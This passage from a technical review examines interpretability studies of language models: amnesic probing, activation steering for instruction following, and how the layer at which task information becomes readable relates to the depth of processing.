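A better test is to remove the entire INLP subspace while the network is running and measure how well the network still does its task. Jiang credits this method, called amnesic probing, to Elazar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021. Removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what they contain, so Jiang compared each result with the result of removing a random subspace of the same size.

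For parity and permutations, this reversed the earlier conclusion. Removing the subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of the four-layer networks' advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4%. The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average. In one of its four runs, a new probe did little better than chance after INLP removed 23 directions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

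The bracket results are harder to interpret because INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions was also very damaging. Removing only 32 directions showed a clear difference for the transformer, with a loss of 83% for the probe's directions and 4% for random ones.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models on the same tasks. Pythia-160M is a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M has 24. The losses are on the same scale as the normalised drop in the nine-task study, but they measure the model's own performance on the task:

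| Task | Model | Probe accuracy, before and after | Loss, INLP subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.98, 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.99, 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.99, 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, a loss of 0.71 means a model with perfect accuracy would drop to about 65%. The removal was incomplete in most runs, even with up to 256 of 768 directions removed, so Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds. They also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

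These results strongly support the idea that models often use readable information, but they come from favourable cases. Jiang trained or fine-tuned each network to track exactly the quantity the probe predicts, so it would be strange if the network didn't use it. By contrast, an instruction-tuned model can represent a response's word count for many reasons, including ordinary text prediction.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with the nine tasks. For example, they could remove the word-count subspace from an early layer of Llama while it writes and check whether its sentences still have the requested length. They would also have to check that removing a random subspace of the same size does no comparable harm, and that the text remains fluent.

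### The most readable layer and the most fragile layer

Jiang also removed a single probe direction at each layer of the fine-tuned models. This doesn't test whether a model needs the information, but it does show where the model is most sensitive to a small disturbance. For brackets, the most sensitive layer came several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
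|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

Layers count from 0 here, so layer 11 is the last in Pythia-160M and layer 23 is the last in Mamba-130M.

The evidence is clearest for Mamba. For the two transformers, the largest losses have standard deviations of 19 and 23 percentage points over four runs, so the differences in the table could partly be noise. On parity, the pattern didn't appear. Pythia-160M had its best probe and its largest loss at the same layer, and Mamba had no layer where removing the probe's direction did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

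Here too, the result depends on the rule for picking a layer. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probes were near their maximum accuracy from layer 6 onwards. If "readable" means the first layer within half a point of the best accuracy, that layer is between 6 and 10, depending on the run. The most sensitive layer is also in that range.

We also can't tell from sensitivity where the model uses the information. At Mamba's last layer, removing the direction reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But only a rescaling step and the output stage follow that layer, so the model must get its answer from that layer's activations. A better explanation for the small drop is that the model by then encodes the bracket count along so many directions that removing one makes little difference.

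The first version of Jiang's paper, *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, reported as its main result that the layer profiles of different architectures reverse with the task. In Mamba and the recurrent networks, parity was readable mainly at the last layer, whereas in the transformer it became readable gradually. For brackets, the transformer was near its ceiling from the first layer, and most of the other models needed another layer or two. (The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which fits the earlier argument that part of checking JSON takes little computation.) The revision keeps the reversal only as the observation that motivated the study, because Jiang tried and failed to turn it into a rule that predicts new cases.

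The first version also described readable directions as "often functionally necessary", which removing single directions can't establish. Removing a direction around layers 6 and 7 of Pythia-160M caused a drop of roughly 81% in the first version, but 30% at layer 7 in the revision. Jiang originally found no sensitive layer in Mamba because he had probed one vector and removed the direction from another in the same layer. The same mistake would be easy to make with the nine-task probes, which Rocchetti and Ferrara trained on the attention and MLP outputs, not on the residual stream.

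### Adding an instruction to the activations

In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations, rather than removing information, and see whether the model starts to follow an instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this for instructions about format, length and the presence of particular words. They used the tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B.

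To find a vector for JSON, they gave the model pairs of prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", once alone and once with a request for JSON added. They took the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences. With $N$ pairs, where $x_{i,\ell}$ is the activation without the instruction and $x^{+}_{i,\ell}$ the one with it,

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x^{+}_{i,\ell} - x_{i,\ell}\right), \qquad u_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

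Averaging over many requests should cancel out their individual topics, such as Messi, and leave what the JSON instruction adds. While the model responds to a new prompt, the method adds $c\,u_\ell$ to the activation at every position of one layer. For format instructions, $c$ brings the activation in the direction of $u_\ell$ to the level that is typical when the instruction is present. If prompts with the instruction average 12 in this direction and the current activation is at 4, then $c = 8$.

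Without a written instruction, the models met the format requirement about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, accuracy was between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

To control length, Stolfo and colleagues used a vector for general conciseness, based on instructions such as "Be concise". In one example, Phi-3's response to a request for a film plot was 324 words long without steering, 81 with a steering weight of 20 and 23 with a weight of 40. The vector also helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences. This is evidence that the vector controls length, but not that the model counts, because shorter responses are more likely to meet any upper limit.

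Stolfo and colleagues first built exclusion vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". Adding these vectors made the forbidden word more likely. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked much better at keeping the word out. At the end of the prompt, a large part of what an exclusion request adds to the activations seems to be the word itself, much as for an inclusion request. This does not support the idea that models treat the two requests very differently from the start, although it concerns the request and not the response that follows.

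### Do the best steering layers match the probing order?

Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each instruction by trying several and keeping the one that worked best without making the text repetitive. The layers can be set beside the nine-task results:

| Constraint | Where the nine-task probes succeed | Steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | first layers | 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B; 6 of 32 in Phi-3 |
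| Length | first layers | 12 of 32 in Phi-3; 16 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B |
| Word exclusion | first layers | 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B; 28 of 32 in Phi-3 |
| Word inclusion | peak in later layers | 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B; 24 or 26 of 32 in Phi-3 |

The steering layers don't match the early group. In Gemma 2 2B, which is in both studies, probes detect valid JSON in the first layers, but the best layer for steering toward JSON is halfway through the network.

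However, the steering layers are only rough estimates. For format, Stolfo and colleagues compared layers on eight test prompts per instruction, so one response changes the score by 12.5 points. The best layer for an instruction could also change a lot with whether the prompt included that instruction. In Gemma 2 2B, it moved from 11 to 23 for quoting the response and from 17 to 7 for writing in lowercase. For the word constraints, they tried only layers 22 and 24 in Gemma 2 2B and layers 24, 26 and 28 in Phi-3, so their results don't show whether an early layer would have worked.

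There is also no strong reason to expect a match. The probes classify a response that already exists, while the steering vector represents a request at the end of the prompt and has to influence text that the model hasn't written yet. A probe can detect a missing brace at layer 2 even if the decision to write a brace depends on layer 13. Because Stolfo and colleagues did not steer for topic, sentiment or toxicity, their results can't be used to test whether meaning comes later than form.

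### Syntax that is readable but not expressed

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for information that a model has but fails to use. They tested whether a model can tell who performs an action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets only the first kind of sentence right.

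The study used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between the two kinds. It compared three scores: one for the model's answers when asked who leaves, one for the answers from applying the model's output stage directly to an intermediate layer, and the accuracy of the best linear probe. In all seven models, the probe's overall score was at least as high as the intermediate-layer score, which was at least as high as the model's average score.

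The gap was largest for "promised" sentences in Qwen3-0.6B, where the tuned model answered 25% correctly and the probe 90%. Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 58% of these sentences, while the probe was right for all of them.

Both examples have problems. A probe can succeed on "promised" sentences by learning which verbs go with which answer, even if the model doesn't represent who leaves. Lu and colleagues tested for this by keeping all sentences with a given verb out of the training data. In the six smaller models, the probes then did much worse on "promised" sentences, so the 90% accuracy is weak evidence that those models represent the structure of the sentence. The probes held up well only in Qwen3-14B, where a probe on the second noun and the verb was 94% accurate on new verbs, compared with 96% when no verbs were held out.

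For Qwen3-14B, the model's own score is in doubt. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that list both options and averaged over both orders, the model was right on 94% or 96% of the "promised" sentences, depending on the prompt. So much of its apparent failure may come from the order of the options or the form of the question. It is plausible that a model can fail to express what a probe can read, but neither of the most striking cases establishes this.

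Their interventions are more informative about layers. They first steered Qwen3-0.6B along the probe's direction, at strengths from −5 to 5, and none of the answers they were trying to change flipped. The model need not respond to the direction a probe finds, as in Jiang's two-coordinate example.

They then copied activations at the two nouns and the verb from one sentence into another, one layer at a time. The table shows how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the copied activations came from a correct case than when they came from an incorrect one:

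| Model | Layer with the best probe | Best layer for copying | Difference in corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the base models, copying worked best at or near the layer with the best probe, but in the tuned models it worked best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers.

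The exact size of the ten-layer gap is uncertain. For "promised" sentences alone, the best probe in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B was at layer 19, which would reduce the gap to seven. In Qwen3-14B, the effect was between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27, so its peak is not very distinct.

Lu and colleagues copied activations only at the probe's best layer and later ones, so their experiment could not have found an earlier layer that worked better. On the bracket task, Jiang's models were most sensitive to removal at earlier layers.

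## What does the ordering say about how deeply a model processes a task?

Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the nine tasks depend on information at different levels of abstraction, with basic structural and lexical skills in the early layers and meaning and style in the later ones. The probe curves are much better evidence that a model needs only a layer or two for "write four words" than that it needs twenty or so for "write a positive review".

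### Enough layers and necessary layers

If a linear probe at layer 2 can separate valid JSON responses from invalid ones in a dataset, then separating them takes at most two layers of processing and a weighted sum. This limit applies only to that dataset, where the probe may rely on shortcuts.

A probe that first succeeds at layer 20 also gives an upper limit on how many layers the model needs to compute the information, but a much less useful one, because three layers might be enough. The information may already be there at layer 3 in a form that the probe can't use, or the model may compute it later than it could, since training doesn't directly reward finishing early.

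Li and colleagues' object-tracking models show that a late label can mislead. Most were versions of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, trained to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. In some models, a linear probe could detect the parity of the final order (whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of swaps) from around layer 2. In others, the probe could detect it only at the last layer or not at all.

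Yet the models in which it never succeeded still predicted the order correctly, and the order determines the parity. This can happen if, for example, the six possible orders of three objects are points evenly spaced around a circle, alternately even and odd. A straight line can separate any one point from the other five, but it can't separate the even points from the odd ones.

Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which kind of model emerged. A researcher who probed one of the "late" models might have concluded that parity needs all 12 layers, when two can be enough.

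### Three explanations for a late label

Meaning may appear after form because later layers represent more abstract content. A label that appears late may instead take more steps to compute, each of which needs the result of the one before. Or the model may have the information early and only later recode it into a linear form, for example because it is about to write the answer.

These explanations make similar predictions for most of the nine tasks. They differ for a structural task with many steps and for a semantic task with strong word cues:

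| Explanation | Parity or deeply nested brackets | Obvious sentiment, as in "I hated it" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | early, because they concern form | late, because it concerns meaning |
| Steps | late, and later for longer or deeper examples | early, because one word is enough |
| Recoding | late where the model is about to give the answer, perhaps never elsewhere | late where the model is about to give the answer |

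Under the steps explanation, parity appears late in the layers only if the model tracks each change in turn instead of using a method that needs only a fixed number of layers.

Jin and colleagues' film reviews and coin flips resemble these two cases. Coin flips are a parity problem, since a coin is still heads up only after an even number of flips. They were harder for the probes than the film reviews, although the abstraction explanation predicts that parity should be readable first. In the Qwen family, larger models also levelled off later on coin flips, against the usual trend. This may be because they got further with the problem, but the test set was small, so it could be noise.

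The nine-task study can't distinguish the explanations, because its structural tasks all take few steps and its semantic tasks use ordinary text, where context matters. It would help to add a request for a sentence with an even number of words, which is purely structural but requires an exact count, and a set of very short reviews in which a single word settles the sentiment. If the even-number task appeared in later layers than the short reviews, abstraction would be a poor explanation of the order.

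### Longer series need deeper layers

The best evidence for the steps explanation is the way Li and colleagues' models combined rearrangements. Doing this one at a time would take about one layer per rearrangement, far more than the models had. Instead, the models appear to combine neighbouring stretches and double their length at each layer. If $c_{t,0}$ is the rearrangement at position $t$, the method is

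$$c_{t,\ell} = c_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; c_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

where the product means applying the left-hand stretch and then the right-hand one. After layer $\ell$, each position covers the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. Eight rearrangements take three layers and 100 take seven.

Two kinds of measurement fit this method. Linear probes could identify the final order for exponentially longer series at deeper layers. The researchers also ran each model on two series that differed only in the first rearrangement, and copied activations for the opening stretch from one run into the other. The deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they had to copy to change the answer. (They point out that such patterns are necessary for the method but don't prove that a model uses exactly this one.)

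Rearranging objects is no more abstract at step 64 than at step 4, so depth here reflects the amount of sequential work. This doesn't show that the layers were necessary, because with three objects, one method needs only a fixed number of layers for a series of any length. None of the models appeared to use it for the full order. With five objects, mathematical theory implies that the required depth grows with the length of the series, which a probe curve could not have established.

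### Two steps in one prompt

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for sequential steps in ordinary language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They built 15 tasks that each combine two operations. In one, the model had to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" became "Slow". Each prompt contained five solved examples and no explanation, so the model had to infer both operations.

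The first experiment blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. A model that has already picked up an operation by that layer can still carry it out. As the block moved to later layers, the models typically went from producing an intermediate answer, such as "slow", to the final one. This suggests that the models picked up the two operations at different depths.

The second experiment, cross-task patching, tested whether the model represents each operation separately. The researchers averaged the activations at the last token over 100 prompts for a combined task, then inserted the average into prompts for just one of the operations, without any examples. They measured how much of the benefit of having examples this recovered:

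$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with patching} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

They used the layer where patching worked best. For six representative tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, they report an average strength of 0.66. Over all 15 tasks, their results average 0.60, but the average hides a sharp split:

| Type of combined task | Average strength, first operation | Average strength, second operation |
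|---|---|---|
| Look something up, then change its case or translate it (9 tasks) | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Pick an item from a list, then do something with it (6 tasks) | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is weak evidence of a separate representation, because the test prompts for the second operation contain a single item. Picking the last item from a one-item list changes nothing, so a vector for the whole combined task would also give the right answer. The 0.93 is more convincing, because a vector for "find the opposite and capitalise it" would produce "Slow" when the correct answer is "slow".

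Yang and colleagues also applied the model's output stage to intermediate layers, a method known as the logit lens. Intermediate answers were most prominent in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook them a few layers later. In the capitalisation task, a change of form therefore comes after an operation on meaning. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that form comes first, but it makes sense if depth reflects the order of the steps, since the model needs the word before it can capitalise it. The researchers acknowledge choosing operations that are easy to tell apart, which probably made the sequence clearer than it would be for more similar ones.

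They then tried the blocking experiment on 69 realistic prompts from TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions. They blocked attention only to the constraints, such as "the answer needs to be JSON", and had another language model score the responses of Qwen2.5 7B from 0 to 10. Scores for output format rose sharply when the block began between layers 17 and 20 of 28. Scores for including required content and for tone rose more gradually.

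Format information therefore appears in later layers here than in the nine-task study. As with the steering layers for JSON, the results are compatible, because checking a finished response is a different task from writing one. The scores are also a bit rough, since one of the format requirements was UTF-8 encoding, which nobody can check by reading the text.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

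If a layer's depth reflects a step in processing the task, harder problems should make more use of the later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign of this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later computations, and almost none on those at later tokens, but it still affected the prediction of the current token. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token prediction.

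To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had only 20 examples, so the tests could have missed a small effect.

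Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where a model switches from building up information to refining its prediction, which they call its effective depth. They measured it in three ways, with these results for the tuned 7B model, whose 28 layers count from 0:

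| Measure of the switch | Everyday language | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to reinforce what is already in the residual stream | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Logit lens prediction gets halfway to the final one | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The top five tokens start to overlap with the final five | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Difficulty has little effect on where the switch occurs here, but the choice of measure moves it by up to nine layers. The measures can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B model, the halfway point was layer 20 on everyday language, layer 24 on competition mathematics and layer 1 on school mathematics.

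In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that such tests were too imprecise to detect a difference, because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty vaguely. Their own test used short family stories ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which a single word completes. They defined difficulty as the number of relationships the model had to combine, from two to ten, and used 100 stories at each level.

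In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did badly at every difficulty level. Models also started passing information between tokens at earlier layers when the chains were longer. This suggests that models adjust to difficulty, but only to a limited extent. A difference of a few layers on one kind of puzzle would be easy to miss in an average over whole answers.

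The amount of work done per layer also varies between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 10 of 28 in the small model corresponds roughly to layer 17 of 48 in the large one. They interpret this to mean that the larger model does the same computation in smaller steps. If so, a label that appears at layer 17 in the larger model doesn't need 17 layers, because the smaller model computes it in about 10.

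A label can even appear late without any steps that build on one another. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a possibility called ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar updates and their errors partly cancel out. Suppose every layer adds an independent, noisy estimate of a yes-or-no label to the residual stream. After $\ell$ layers, the signal has grown $\ell$ times but the noise only $\sqrt{\ell}$ times, so a probe's accuracy is

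$$\Phi(s\sqrt{\ell}),$$

where $s$ is the strength of one layer's signal relative to its noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.5$, accuracy passes 0.9 at layer 7. With $s = 0.25$, it does so at layer 27. The second label is merely fainter, but its curve would look like that of a task that needs deep processing. This is a toy model, but sentiment or topic could be late partly for this reason.

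### When the answer takes its final form

Recoding matters most for methods that apply the model's own output stage to intermediate layers, because those layers may contain the answer in a different form from the last one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear adjustment at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the model's final choice was a word such as "the", that word became the top prediction at around layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at around layer 20.

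One interpretation of this ordering is that easier words need less computation. But much of the early success may be luck, since a layer that always guesses "the" will be right whenever the answer is "the". In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses.

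Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. When an answer had three tokens, as in "New York City", Pythia's top prediction settled on the first token at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is easier to predict because it follows "New York", though it is no less abstract than "New". The layer at which information appears can therefore depend on how much of the answer comes before it.

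Gupta and colleagues also found that models answering a sentiment question had "positive" and "negative" among their top candidates by the middle layers, but chose between them later. To check this, they copied activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The models still answered A, B, C or D when the copying was done at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was done at a late layer. Sentiment can thus appear only in late layers at the position where a model has to state it, even if a probe could find it at a much earlier layer in the tokens of the review.

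Fine-tuning can also change the depth at which an answer becomes readable. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, adjusting only the attention steps with LoRA or updating all the weights. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of familiar length. With LoRA, family words became readable at about the same depth as before training, and that depth was the same for easy and hard stories. With full fine-tuning, they became readable in much earlier layers, particularly in larger models, and harder stories took more layers.

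The depth at which the answer appears therefore depends on training as well as on the task. Part of the shift may come from changes in how intermediate layers represent words, since full training can alter those representations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fully trained models also began combining relationships at earlier layers. They lost their general language ability in the process, while the LoRA models kept theirs. A model that has to handle all kinds of text may not be able to devote its first layers to one task.

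### Stopping early, removing layers and placing a probe

These findings could be used for early exit, in which a model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction is good enough. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions at layer 10 were almost twice as likely to match the final ones when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. This suggests that early exit would save computation mostly on the least informative tokens. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether a whole response produced this way would still meet a request for, say, a positive review.

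Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a larger loss on mathematics. Layers that look redundant on one task can matter on another, so early readability on the nine tasks would be a poor guide to which layers a model can do without.

The best layer and token position for a probe that monitors one model may not carry over to another. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then zeroed the activations at one layer, either only at full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In GPT-2, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary for a correct answer in five of 12 layers. The same was true of one layer in 24 in a DeepSeek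 model and of none in Gemma.
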